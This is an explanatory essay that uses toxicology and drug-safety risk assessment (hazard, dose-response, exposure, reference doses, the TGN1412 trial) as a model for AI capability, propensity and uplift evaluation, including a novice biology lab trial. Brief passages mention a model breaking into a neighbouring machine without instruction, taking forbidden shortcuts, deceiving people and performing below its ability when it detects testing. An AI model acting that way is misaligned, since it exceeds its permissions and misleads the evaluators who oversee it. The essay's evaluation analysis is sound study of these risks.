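# Hazard, exposure and population outcomes: toxicology and drug safety as models for AI evaluation

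## How safety testing is divided into stages

Toxicology is the study of the harm that chemicals do to living things. Drug safety is the corresponding study for medicines, from the first laboratory tests of a compound to the years after doctors begin prescribing it. Regulators in both fields measure three things separately: the harm a substance can do, how much of it people are exposed to, and what happens to populations once it is in use. People who evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) do three roughly parallel things: they test what a system can do, test what it tends to do, and try to measure its effects on people and institutions. Toxicologists and drug safety researchers have argued over their methods for half a century, which gives AI evaluators a long record to learn from.

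### Hazard and risk

A hazard is the harm an agent can cause under some circumstances, whether or not anyone is exposed to the agent. Exposure is contact between people and the agent, and assessors describe it by amount, frequency, duration and route. Risk is the probability and severity of harm at a stated exposure.

A regulator who knows only that a substance is hazardous cannot work out how many people will fall ill, because that depends on how much of it they take in. The National Academies' *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, the first chapter of a 1983 book that specialists call the Red Book, gives the example of a solvent that gives off a toxic vapour. The hazard is the same wherever the solvent is used, but someone using it in a small, poorly ventilated room runs a much larger risk than someone using it outdoors, because they breathe in far more of the vapour.

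### Why Congress asked for the Red Book

The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) came out of a decade of disputes over chemicals. Earlier American regulators had worried mostly about poisoning. Their scientists ran short animal studies, found a dose with no observed effect, and applied a safety factor to set the amount they would allow people. In the 1970s attention moved to cancer and other harms that can take years to appear. Better instruments also let chemists detect suspect substances at concentrations that earlier methods would have missed. But scientists had tested only about 7,000 of more than five million known substances for their ability to cause cancer, and had firmly linked fewer than 30 agents to cancer in humans.

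Agencies filled the gaps with different assumptions. The 2026 essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* reports that four federal agencies produced very different risk estimates from the same studies. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the Consumer Product Safety Commission used different statistical assumptions and different ways of extrapolating from high doses to low ones.

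The choice of formula alone can have this effect. In one case from the National Academies chapter, scientists applied three mathematical models to the same experiment on a nitrosamine, a cancer-causing compound, to estimate the dose that would give cancer to one rat in a million. They got 0.03, 0.04 and 2.7 parts per billion, so the highest estimate was ninety times the lowest.

Regulators also reached different decisions about formaldehyde. According to Putnam and Graham's timeline of its regulation, the Consumer Product Safety Commission banned foam insulation containing formaldehyde, the EPA declined to give the chemical priority, a court overturned the ban, and the EPA reversed its position under a new head.

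The Supreme Court added a different kind of pressure in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, a case about benzene in which Justice Stevens (1980) wrote the leading opinion. Benzene is a liquid used in motor fuels, solvents and detergents. Air with 20,000 parts per million (ppm) of it can kill within minutes, and by the mid-1970s studies of workers had tied high exposures to leukaemia. OSHA presumed that no dose of a carcinogen was safe without clear proof, and it set limits at the lowest feasible level. In 1978 it cut the workplace limit for benzene from 10 ppm to 1 ppm. When it proposed the rule, it had asked for comments on whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible limit, but not on whether 10 ppm was dangerous.

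Stevens called the evidence of harm at 10 ppm "sketchy at best". He wrote that OSHA had to find that benzene posed a significant health risk in the workplace before it could tighten the limit. The justices split five to four against the new standard, and only two of them joined the whole of his opinion, so parts of the reasoning never had a majority. Even so, Callahan and Sexton (2007), in *If Cumulative Risk Assessment Is the Answer, What Is the Question?*, credit the decision with a major push towards risk assessment inside the agencies. OSHA could no longer set a limit based on a hazard alone, because it also needed some estimate of what happened to workers at the levels they actually breathed.

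Congress directed the FDA to commission a study from the National Academy of Sciences (Fenner-Crisp and Dellarco, 2016, *Key Elements for Judging the Quality of a Risk Assessment*). The academy's operating arm, the National Research Council, formed a committee in October 1981 that finished its work in January 1983. The committee's job was to advise whether the government should separate risk assessors from regulators, whether one organisation should assess risks for every agency, and whether all agencies should follow the same written guidelines.

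### The four steps

The National Research Council committee divided the assessment of a chemical into four steps. Benzene serves to illustrate them.

Hazard identification determines whether an agent can cause a given illness, such as whether benzene can cause leukaemia. Well-conducted studies of people are the most convincing evidence, but they are hard to carry out and most chemicals have none. Assessors therefore rely on animal experiments, supported by quick laboratory tests and chemical similarity to known carcinogens. This had changed little in the three decades before 2014, when *A Framework for the Next Generation of Risk Science* (Krewski, Westphal and colleagues) still described hazard identification as based largely on animal tests, mostly in rodents.

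In dose-response assessment, the assessor works out how the frequency or severity of the illness changes with the dose. In the standard cancer test of the time, one group of animals got the highest dose they could tolerate and another got half of that. People are usually exposed to much lower doses, so the assessor has to extrapolate from high doses to low ones, and agencies rely on default rules to do this. The assessor also has to extrapolate from animals to humans.

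Exposure assessment estimates who is exposed to the chemical, how much of it they are exposed to, how often and for how long. In the benzene record, according to Stevens, the industry reported 496 petrochemical employees as exposed in 1970–1975, of whom only 60 were exposed to levels between 1 and 10 ppm. Lowering the limit from 10 to 1 ppm would have done little for most of the others, however dangerous benzene is at high concentrations.

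Risk characterization combines the results of the earlier stages. In the simplest calculation, the assessor multiplies the number of people at each level of exposure by the probability of illness at that level, then adds up the products. The committee remarked that this step needs no further scientific knowledge, although the assessor still has to decide how to group people of different sensitivity and state how uncertain the total is.

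Not every assessment goes through all four steps. An assessor may find no harm at the first step and stop there, and some laws require action on hazard alone, as the Delaney Clause does for food additives that cause cancer.

### Assessment and management

All four steps belong to risk assessment. Risk management is deciding what to do about the result, including how much risk to accept, and the regulator weighs the estimated harm against costs, engineering limits and political concerns. The National Research Council committee wanted agencies to keep a clear conceptual distinction between assessment and management. If a chemical's economic importance affects how an assessor reads the tumour data, people have good reason to distrust the estimate and any regulation based on it.

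The committee did not believe that science and policy could be cleanly separated, though. In the National Academies chapter, it counted 25 points in hazard identification, and 13 more in dose-response assessment, where the assessor has to make a judgement. One is whether to count benign tumours as evidence of cancer. Probably only some of them turn malignant, and an assessor who counts them all will often judge more chemicals to be dangerous. The committee called such judgements "risk assessment policy" to distinguish them from decisions about what to regulate. It also saw that an agency could abuse these judgements by making cautious assumptions about the chemicals it wanted to restrict and lenient ones about the rest.

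One proposed solution was to move assessment into a separate organisation. *Organizational Arrangements for Risk Assessment*, the third chapter of the National Academies' book, reports that most agencies had made little effort to separate their assessors sharply from their rule-makers. The committee still rejected the proposal, because a reorganisation would produce no new data and would make assessors less responsive to what regulators needed and when. It asked agencies to write down their assessments with the reason for each choice, and to submit major assessments to independent scientific review. It also wanted uniform guidelines that set the usual choices in advance but allowed exceptions where the evidence justified them.

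Callahan and Sexton report that only the EPA followed the recommendation on guidelines, and that it published its first set for carcinogens in 1986. Efforts to write guidance for all the agencies together failed, according to Fenner-Crisp and Dellarco. But a 2009 review by the National Academies recommended keeping the four steps, and in January 2021 the EPA still described its own framework in the committee's terms. The older complaint also persists. The Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, argues that management choices still influence risk assessments and distort official estimates of what regulation achieves.

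### The sequence for a new drug

A new medicine is tested in stages that follow a fixed order. Its developer first tests the compound in the laboratory and in animals to look for toxic effects and choose a safe starting dose for people. Phase 1 trials give it to a small group, often of healthy volunteers, to learn what doses they tolerate. Phase 2 trials test the drug in patients with the disease to find early signs of benefit and common side effects. Phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in much larger groups, often thousands of people. The regulator then reviews the results and approves or refuses the drug. Postmarket study follows approval, because a harm too rare to appear among a few thousand trial patients may appear among millions of users. Requiring approval also affects who has to produce the evidence. The National Academies chapter points out that an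 agency with the power to approve a product can require its maker to submit enough data for a full assessment, while agencies that step in only afterwards, as with limits on emissions, mostly have to find the data themselves.

### The AI counterparts

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do when testers try to get its best performance. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, describes this as a search for an upper bound on the model's abilities, in which testers give the model extra tools and supporting software. For example, testers might put a model on a practice computer network with a full set of hacking tools, let it try many times to break in, and record whether it ever succeeds.

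A propensity evaluation measures how often a system behaves in a given way when it could do otherwise. The same tester might give the same model a routine maintenance job on a network where breaking into a neighbouring machine would save time, and count the runs in which the model breaks in without being told to. One system can get very different results on the two tests. Grey and Segerie discuss deception under both headings because a model may be able to deceive people but seldom do it.

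Societal impact measurement means measuring what happens to people and institutions once a system is in use. For example, a researcher could check whether applicants from some groups get fewer interviews after employers adopt software that ranks job applicants. The "forever chemicals" essay uses ranking software to illustrate cumulative harm. An outright rejection is easy to see, but a slightly lower ranking, repeated over many applications, can do as much damage without being noticed.

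The proposed correspondence with the older fields looks like this.

| Question | Toxicology | Drug safety | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What harm can the agent do? | Hazard identification and dose-response assessment | Laboratory and animal tests | Capability evaluation |
| How much of it do people meet? | Exposure assessment | Dose, length of treatment and number of patients | Propensity evaluation |
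| What happens to populations in use? | Epidemiology | Postmarket study | Societal impact measurement |

The middle row is a weak match because a propensity is a disposition of the system, while exposure is a fact about the world around it. Solvent in a sealed can exposes nobody, and analysing the liquid does not show how many people open such cans indoors. Similarly, if a model takes a forbidden shortcut in one task out of 10,000, that rate is the same whether ten people use the model or ten million do. To predict the number of incidents, an assessor must multiply the rate by the number of tasks people give the model, and no test of the model will show how many tasks that is.

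Propensity is a rate, so it is more like the frequency of side effects in a drug trial than like exposure. It depends partly on circumstances, because a model's behavior varies with its tools and opportunities, which Grey and Segerie call affordances. A tester can vary these on purpose, but someone still has to do the equivalent of exposure assessment by finding out which of those circumstances occur in real use and how often.

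### How a choice of method can hide a policy choice

The title of *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* refers to PFAS, a family of synthetic chemicals used in raincoats and food packaging. Around 1961, toxicologists at DuPont noticed that low doses seemed to enlarge rats' livers. According to the essay, the company suppressed the evidence, and public research took decades to catch up. The essay predicts that AI companies will be tempted to suppress evidence too, since they hold most of the evidence about their own products.

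The essay's main argument is that whoever sets the default assumptions of an assessment controls its conclusions without having to defend a political position openly. Its clearest example is American radiation limits, which have long rested on the assumption that every dose adds some risk of cancer. In May 2025 a presidential order directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider that assumption and to adopt fixed limits within eighteen months. According to the essay, the order cited no new evidence and was meant to speed up reactor construction. Changing the assumption would make a decision to accept more risk look like a scientific correction.

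The author sees the same danger when a developer declares a model fit for release, because outsiders often cannot tell how much the choice of test determined the result. The essay names no release in which this happened, so for AI the claim remains a warning. Still, a model that shows no dangerous ability in one attempt without tools may show one when given a hundred attempts with tools. Grey and Segerie note that even trivial changes to a prompt's format can change a score. If the developer chooses the test conditions and also decides what score is low enough, a commercial decision can be mistaken for a measurement.

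The essay proposes separating risk assessment from risk management, so that companies and governments have to say openly how much risk they are accepting. It overstates the Red Book's position when it says the book drew a hard line between the two. The Red Book committee expected policy judgements to remain part of the science and asked assessors to disclose them. For an AI developer, that would mean publishing the number of attempts, the tools and the reasons for choosing them, and stating separately what result would stop a release.

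Better measurement may also fail to settle much. The essay quotes the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who distrusted risk assessment and feared that ever finer calculation would become a permanent excuse for delay. The author partly agrees and wants action on the AI harms people already report while the methods improve. The author also concedes that the analogy has limits. The set of chemicals to regulate is reasonably finite and the physics of radiation is stable, whereas AI models keep multiplying and a minor change can alter how safe one is. Restricting a system that produces text and images also raises free-expression questions that restricting a solvent does not.

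## Testing for hazard and setting a safe dose

Toxicologists usually learn whether a chemical is harmful, and at what dose, from the same experiment. They divide rats or mice into groups, leave one group untreated as a control, and give each of the others a different daily dose, measured in milligrams of chemical per kilogram of body weight (mg/kg/day). After 90 days, or two years in the usual cancer study, they compare the weight, blood and organs of the treated animals with those of the controls.

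Animal tests mostly use doses far higher than people receive, because the groups of animals are small. Suppose a chemical gives a tumour to one animal in 1,000 at the dose people receive. A tester with 50 animals at that dose has only about a 5% chance of seeing at least one such tumour. At a dose that gives tumours to one animal in five, the tester can expect about ten animals with tumours. High doses make weak effects detectable, but someone then has to estimate the effect at the doses people receive.

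### Finding the highest harmless dose

EPA's *Reference Dose (RfD)* (1993), which explains how the agency sets limits for harms other than cancer, includes a hypothetical study of rats. Three groups receive 1, 5 or 25 mg/kg/day for 90 days. At 1 mg the rats show no effects. At 5 mg they gain 2% less weight than the controls and their liver enzymes rise, but their tissues look normal under the microscope. At 25 mg they gain 20% less weight than the controls and their livers become enlarged and fatty.

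In this example the EPA treats the changes at 5 mg as real but harmless. That makes 5 mg the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest dose in the experiment with no statistically or biologically significant sign of harm. The 25 mg dose is the lowest-observed-adverse-effect level (LOAEL). The NOAEL depends on a judgement about what counts as harm. A toxicologist who interpreted the rise in enzymes as early liver damage would put the NOAEL at 1 mg, and the limit for people would be five times lower.

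A chemical often causes several kinds of harm. When it does, the assessor uses the one with the lowest NOAEL, assuming that a dose too small to cause that harm will not cause the others. If species react differently and nobody knows which is most like humans, the EPA relies on the most sensitive species.

The NOAEL can only be one of the doses the experimenter chose, so in the rat study the first real damage might begin at 6 mg or at 24. It also doesn't reflect how steeply harm increases with dose. And a small study is more likely to miss an effect, so a careless experimenter who tests few animals may report a higher NOAEL than a careful one who tests many.

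Toxicologists developed the benchmark dose to deal with these problems. The assessor fits a curve through the results for all the groups and reads off the dose that produces a chosen amount of harm, such as fatty livers in 10% more animals than in the control group. The assessor then takes the lower end of the confidence interval around that dose as the starting point. A small study gives a wide interval and therefore a lower starting point, so a company that wants a higher limit has a reason to test more animals. Someone still has to choose the 10% and the shape of the curve.

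### From the animal dose to the reference dose

Suppose the NOAEL in a long-term animal study is 10 mg/kg/day. The assessor then divides it by 10 because people may be more sensitive than the animals, and by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others. The result, 0.1 mg/kg/day, is the reference dose, which the assessor judges unlikely to harm people, including sensitive people, if they take it in every day over a lifetime. For an adult who weighs 70 kg, it is 7 mg a day.

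The divisors are called uncertainty factors, and the EPA's 1993 guidelines add further ones when the data are poorer.

| Reason for the factor | Standard size |
|---|---|
| People differ in sensitivity | 10 |
| The data come from animals | 10 |
| The study was too short to show long-term effects | 10 |
| The study found no harmless dose, so the assessor starts from the LOAEL | 10 |
| Professional judgement about other strengths and weaknesses of the data | More than 0 and up to 10, normally 1 |

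The hypothetical rat study lasted only 90 days, so the total factor is 1,000, and dividing the NOAEL of 5 mg/kg/day by it gives a limit of 0.005 mg/kg/day. The EPA then raises the limit slightly to 0.006 because the study used 250 animals in each group. If the experimenters hadn't tested the 5 mg dose and had to start from 25 mg, the same method would give 0.003. Missing data makes the limit stricter, which the agency also sees as an incentive for others to produce the data.

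The EPA admits that the original choice of a factor of ten, made in the 1950s, seems to have been "rather arbitrary", although an analysis of data published in 1983 gave it some support. According to FEMA, the federal disaster agency, the EPA typically sets each factor at 10 or 3, and the combined reduction ranges from 10-fold to 3,000-fold.

The EPA puts the uncertainty in a reference dose at perhaps a factor of ten and warns against treating the dose as a line between safe and unsafe. It dropped the older term "safety factor" partly because it suggested a complete absence of risk. Exposure assessment covers whether anyone takes in more than the reference dose.

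### Thresholds and straight lines

A reference dose only makes sense if some dose is harmless. The EPA assumes this is true for most kinds of poisoning, because the body can repair or compensate for some damage. For example, a liver keeps working after losing some of its cells, and illness appears only when the losses are large. Toxicologists call the dose at which harm begins a threshold.

For cancer, by contrast, the agency has traditionally assumed that even a tiny dose could carry a tiny risk, because a few molecular changes in a single cell may be enough to start a tumour. The simplest version of this assumption is the linear no-threshold model, in which the added risk is proportional to the dose all the way down to zero.

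Suppose 100 units of some agent cause cancer in 10% of the people who receive them. Under a linear model, one unit causes cancer in 0.1%, so if a million people each receive one unit, 1,000 of them get cancer from it. Under a model with a threshold at five units, none of them do. Both models can fit the result at 100 units equally well.

Studies of people who receive low doses seldom show which model is right, because the increase in cancer they are looking for is very small compared with the normal rate. About 40% of Americans develop cancer at some point in their lives, says David Brenner, a radiation researcher at Columbia University, in Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026). By the usual statistical formula, a study would need nearly four million people in each of two groups to reliably detect a rise from 40% to 40.1%.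 The choice of model at low doses is therefore partly a choice about how much caution to apply when there isn't enough data.

### The American disputes of 2025 and 2026

Both kinds of default came under political pressure in the United States. For radiation, Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider the linear model. The order also covers a rule "predicated on" that model, as quoted by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The rule requires nuclear operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when they already meet the legal limit.

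The NRC's proposal, published in July 2026, would drop the ALARA requirement but keep the existing limits of 5 rem a year for workers and 0.1 rem a year for the public. It would also keep the linear model, although Greenberg Traurig's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* reports that the proposal narrows where the model applies. The Department of Energy had already removed ALARA from its own regulations, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

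The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to telling drivers to obey a 55-mile-an-hour limit and also to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable. He said it left reactor designers unsure what to aim for. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replied, in the same Texas Public Radio report, that without ALARA companies would lose their incentive to maintain the practices that protect workers and the public. The new rule could take effect early in 2027.

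The NRC largely kept its estimate of the risk and proposed to require less effort to reduce it. This was less drastic than what the order seemed to invite. It was also more honest in one respect, because people who object can argue about that decision directly, without first having to argue about the biology of low doses.

The dispute at the EPA is over who makes the judgements. Since 1985 the agency's Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) has published hazard findings and reference doses for use across the agency. In April 2026 the EPA's deputy administrator handed that work to the offices that write the regulations (Fotouhi, 2026, *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments*). He told those offices to review past decisions that relied on IRIS values, and said the agency would add a disclaimer to the IRIS website. The existing assessments stay public.

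Fotouhi mainly objected that IRIS made a cautious choice at every step and that the caution accumulated. He cited ethylene oxide, a gas that sterilises medical equipment. Critics had said its IRIS value was at least 10,000 times lower than the levels that occur naturally in the human body. He added that the dose-response model and the use of a statistical upper limit had together made the value up to five times too strict.

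Stacking safety factors can make a limit too strict. Two tenfold factors lower it a hundredfold, yet few people will be both unusually sensitive and exposed to a chemical that is unusually worse for humans than for rats. But the ethylene oxide figures are weak evidence for this complaint. Correcting a fivefold error would still leave the value about 2,000 times below the natural level, so something else must explain most of the gap. Using an upper statistical limit is also a deliberate precaution, and removing it does not show that the gas is safer.

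Fotouhi's claim that the choice of uncertainty factors and curve shapes is a matter of "science policy" has better support, since the Red Book committee thought so too. His remedy is harder to reconcile with that committee's call for uniform guidelines. The EPA had already reported in 1993 that different programmes had derived different acceptable doses for the same chemical, and that outsiders suspected the programmes of tampering with the science.

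The Environmental Protection Network's *Former EPA Officials Warn EPA Directive Will Leave Communities Less Protected* says the change would effectively end IRIS as a central and independent source. Scientists told the news organisation ProPublica that the reviews could extend to long-settled standards, such as the limit for arsenic in drinking water. These are still predictions, and it will be important to see whether the offices' new values are consistently higher or consistently lower than the old ones.

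### How well the tests predict harm in people

These calculations start from animal data, so their accuracy depends on how closely the animals resemble people. The National Academies' *Building Confidence in New Evidence Streams for Human Health Risk Assessment* (2023), an EPA-sponsored review, found that tests in mammals can generally identify hazards to humans but are less reliable for predicting how strongly people will respond at a given dose. The tests are fairly good at predicting cancer and worse at predicting damage to the developing brain or effects on the mammary gland. The committee found very few high-quality reviews on the subject and urged caution about conclusions drawn from studies that were not systematic reviews.

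*Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Maertens, Golden and colleagues, 2022) reports less encouraging figures. In one pharmaceutical industry study of 150 compounds, tests in rodents predicted 43% of the side effects that people had. In another study, of 182 compounds, tests in all species combined correctly identified 48% of the harmful compounds and 84% of the harmless ones.

Repeating an animal test does not always give the same result. Of 670 chemicals that had corroded animals' eyes in one test, 70% did so in a repeat, 20% had a mild effect and 10% had none. Across six standard tests, about a third of repeats failed to detect the toxic property. Rat and mouse results on whether a chemical causes cancer matched in only 57% of 317 cases. Maertens and colleagues reason that if rat results cannot predict mouse results, they are unlikely to predict human results any better.

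Several of these researchers work at a Johns Hopkins centre that develops alternatives to animal testing, and their figures combine many kinds of harm and study design. The National Academies committee declined to draw a general conclusion about how variable animal tests are, partly because studies of the same thing often differ in design. Still, both accounts suggest that an animal test is better at identifying a possible hazard than at giving a precise number, and that finding no harm is only weak evidence of safety.

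The alternatives to testing on mammals are tests on human cells, tests on simpler animals such as zebrafish, and computer models that predict toxicity from chemical structure. A laboratory can grow heart cells from human stem cells and see whether a chemical changes how they beat. For skin allergy, toxicologists run three tests, each covering one step in how the allergy develops, and classify the chemical as an allergen if at least two are positive. In 2007 a National Research Council committee proposed moving routine testing to human cells, but according to the National Academies, most regulators and risk assessors still regard animal studies as the evidence they can act on.

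One obstacle is the lack of a reliable standard for checking the new methods. If developers judge a cell test by its agreement with rat studies, they may reject it for correctly predicting human effects that the rat studies got wrong. The National Academies committee therefore advised the EPA not to use animal results as the only standard. It also wanted developers to state which people, exposure and illness each test is meant to represent. The newer methods already do better in some cases. Maertens and colleagues cite a project in which cell-based tests predicted rare drug-induced liver injuries that the required animal tests had missed.

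Waiting for perfect tests also has a downside. Most chemicals have little or no animal data, and an earlier National Academies report criticized assessors' tendency to leave such chemicals out, as if they posed no risk.

### The TGN1412 trial

A drug trial in London in March 2006 showed how a large safety factor can fail. The drug, TGN1412, was an antibody that activated immune cells by attaching to a protein on their surface. Monkeys had tolerated it well, and the first human volunteers received about one five-hundredth of the monkeys' dose. Within hours, all six men who received the antibody had a severe immune reaction. They needed intensive care as their organs began to fail, but all survived.

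Immunologists later found that an important group of immune cells in those monkeys lacks the protein the antibody attaches to. Dividing the dose by 500 could not correct for this, because an uncertainty factor allows for people being more sensitive than animals to an effect that occurs in both, and this effect could not occur in the monkeys at any dose.

Tests on human cells in a dish had also missed the hazard, because the cells barely reacted when researchers added the antibody in solution. The cells reacted strongly when researchers fixed the same antibody to a surface, which imitates more closely how it works in the body.

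### Capability tests as hazard tests

AI capability evaluations have the same purpose as the high-dose groups in an animal study. Testers create more extreme conditions than ordinary use because a rare or hidden ability might not appear otherwise. Toxicologists have to limit the dose, since too much would poison the animals before they could develop the disease being studied. AI testers can always add more tools or attempts, and in practice they stop when they run out of time or money.

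Most capability tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that a computer can score. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls these "in-vitro" evaluations, biologists' term for experiments in a dish. Like cell tests, benchmarks are quick and repeatable but leave out most of the system that matters. A model may answer virology questions better than an expert and still be of little use to someone who does not know what to ask or cannot tell when an answer is wrong.

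Vaccaro and colleagues make a related criticism of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into giving harmful answers. Testers usually stop once the harmful text appears, and rarely find out whether someone could carry out the instructions or could have found them with a search engine.

### Measuring uplift

An uplift study is the AI evaluation closest to a human trial because it compares how well people do a task with and without an AI system. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions: one group of participants works with ordinary tools such as web search, another works with the AI system, and the AI system works alone. The AI-only condition shows whether participants using the AI system contributed anything or merely passed on its answer.

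Vaccaro and colleagues' main measure is the uplift ratio, U = HAI/H, where HAI is performance with the AI system and H is performance without it. If 10% of people succeed alone and 20% succeed with the AI system, U is 2. If nobody succeeds alone and someone does with the system, U is infinite, which they treat as a warning that calls for the closest scrutiny.

The ratio is easy to understand but can mislead. A rise from 1% to 5% gives a U of 5, while a rise from 40% to 80% gives only 2, although the second adds ten times as many successes. An infinite ratio may also mean very little in a small study. If none of ten people succeed without help and one of ten succeeds with it, chance could easily explain the difference.

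Small studies are common. Vaccaro and colleagues collected public studies of harmful tasks, including one with 24 participants in groups of eight, another with 15 teams, and several that do not give a sample size. The reported ratios range from 0.94 to 2.5. In a report on its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the AI company Anthropic gave a ratio of 2.1 for drafting plans to acquire a biological weapon. A later Anthropic study of the same task found a ratio of 1.5 for that model, so these studies seem to have a repeatability problem similar to that of animal tests.

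Vaccaro and colleagues want larger studies whose designers decide in advance how much uplift would be worrying. They suggest, for example, recruiting enough participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold increase. They also want researchers who report no effect to show that any effect they could have missed is small, because a study with too little statistical power can miss a real difference.

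### The wet-lab trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment of this kind, which took place in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use large language models (LLMs, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use LLMs.

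The participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together imitated the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff gave participants goals but no instructions. The people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

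Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). More people with LLMs succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks pooled together, Hong and colleagues estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that LLMs made success less likely.

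The LLM group got further through the work. A larger share of its members reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and they grew their cells successfully about six days sooner. Assembling DNA went badly, partly because the models often supplied wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. Over the weeks, people with LLMs came to think less of them, while those without them became more convinced that LLMs would have helped.

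The headline result shows less than it seems to because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result does make a fivefold effect of the kind Vaccaro and colleagues mention look unlikely for these novices and models, but a smaller effect could still matter a great deal if the harm were an epidemic.

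The trial's models are also old. Participants started with systems such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last weeks. In later Anthropic figures collected by Vaccaro and colleagues, uplift on a virus-reconstruction task was 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for its successor, Opus 4.5. The difference is small and the sample sizes are missing, but it gives no reason to think the trial's result still holds. Hong and colleagues themselves say the result may be unsuitable as a worst-case estimate.

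The trial also had to use harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones, much as toxicology uses rats in place of people, because it would be unethical to ask volunteers to build a dangerous virus. It left out obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory, and it simplified the DNA work. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking such substitutes by testing whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. But the minimum correlation they suggest is 0.25, which would leave about 94% of the variation unexplained. Their method has not yet been validated, and the numbers in their example are invented for illustration.

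### What could count as a dose

Toxicologists can draw a dose-response curve because they can measure what they give the animals. AI evaluators have several candidates for the equivalent quantity.

The number of attempts is the easiest measure of dose to handle. If a model succeeds at a task in 1% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Repeating this calculation for different numbers of attempts gives a proper dose-response curve, but only where the user can recognise a success and loses little by failing. Someone guessing passwords may be able to try thousands of times, but someone growing cells has to wait days to learn that the cells have died.

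Computing power is a natural measure of dose for a model that works alone, since many models do better when they have more time to work on a problem. Hours of use suit studies of people, who may learn over time how to get better help from a model. Hong's participants had up to 156 hours in the laboratory, and their use of the models ranged from almost none to 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments that LLMs read and write.

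Participants who used the models more did not grow cells significantly more often. Hong and colleagues treat this as evidence against a simple dose-response relation, but the evidence is weak because participants chose how much to use the models. Those who were struggling may have asked more questions, much as sick people take more medicine, and that would hide any benefit. To test for a dose-response relation, researchers would have to assign different amounts of use at random.

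Toxicologists also have difficulty defining dose. The EPA says assessors must decide whether "dose" means the amount a person swallows, the amount the body absorbs or the amount that reaches the organ concerned. For an AI system, the amount swallowed would be the text the model produces, and the amount that reaches the organ would be the correct advice the user understands and follows. The amount of text is easy to count, but the amount of correct advice followed probably matters more. Neither measure transfers well between models, because an hour with a better model may have as much effect as ten hours with a worse one.

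### Why a negative test sets no ceiling

If a model fails a dangerous task in all of 100 independent attempts, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below about 3%. Further failures would lower that figure. The figure applies only to that model with those instructions, tools and limits on computing time.

Other people are likely to change the conditions under which a model was tested, whereas publishing a better method does not change how rats metabolise a chemical. Vaccaro and colleagues list the conditions most likely to increase uplift, including practice with the model, supporting software, more computing time and fine-tuning (further training on a particular subject). Most of these can improve after the test, and none requires the developer to release a new model. A model may also perform below its ability if it detects that it is being tested.

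A developer that uses a test score to decide when stricter safeguards are needed should therefore leave a margin, as toxicologists do, but it is hard to know how large to make it. Toxicologists were eventually able to compare their tenfold factors with data on how much species and people differ. AI evaluators could start collecting similar data by retesting old models with newer tools and recording how much the scores rise.

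Even a well-founded margin would not cover every case, for much the same reason that a factor of 500 did not protect the volunteers in London. A margin multiplies the test result, so it has no effect when that result is zero. If a model fails every attempt because it lacks some tool, multiplying its score will not predict what it can do once somebody supplies the tool.

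## Measuring exposure

To find out whether people take in more than the reference dose, an assessor has to follow the chemical from its source to the body. Suppose a solvent leaks from a factory's underground tank and seeps through the soil into the groundwater, and a nearby family drinks the water from a well. When they shower, they also breathe in solvent that evaporates from the water and absorb a little more through their skin. Assessors call the soil, water and air the pathways of exposure. The ways the solvent enters the body, which here are swallowing, breathing and skin contact, are called the routes.

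The gut absorbs only part of the solvent someone swallows. But the amount swallowed is the easiest measure of exposure to estimate, because the assessor doesn't need to know what the body does with the solvent.

### Calculating a daily dose

The EPA's *Exposure Assessment Tools by Routes* gives a simple formula for the amount a person swallows:

Average daily dose = concentration × intake rate / body weight

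Suppose the well water contains 0.05 mg of solvent per litre, and a 70 kg adult drinks 2 litres of it a day. The adult swallows 0.1 mg of solvent a day, and dividing by body weight gives about 0.0014 mg/kg/day. That is about 1.4% of the reference dose in the earlier example, 0.1 mg/kg/day.

A child who weighs 10 kg and drinks one litre of the same water takes in 0.005 mg/kg/day, or 5% of the reference dose. EXTOXNET's *Exposure Assessment* explains that children get a higher dose than adults under the same conditions because they weigh less.

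Assessors commonly assume that adults drink 2 litres a day. According to *Appendix G*, a guide to calculating doses from drinking water, this figure covers fluids from all sources, so an assessor who uses it for a single well assumes that people drink nothing else. This will overestimate the dose for anyone who drinks bottled water or spends the day at work.

A longer version of the formula allows for exposure that is not constant:

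Average daily dose = (C × IR × EF × ED) / (BW × AT)

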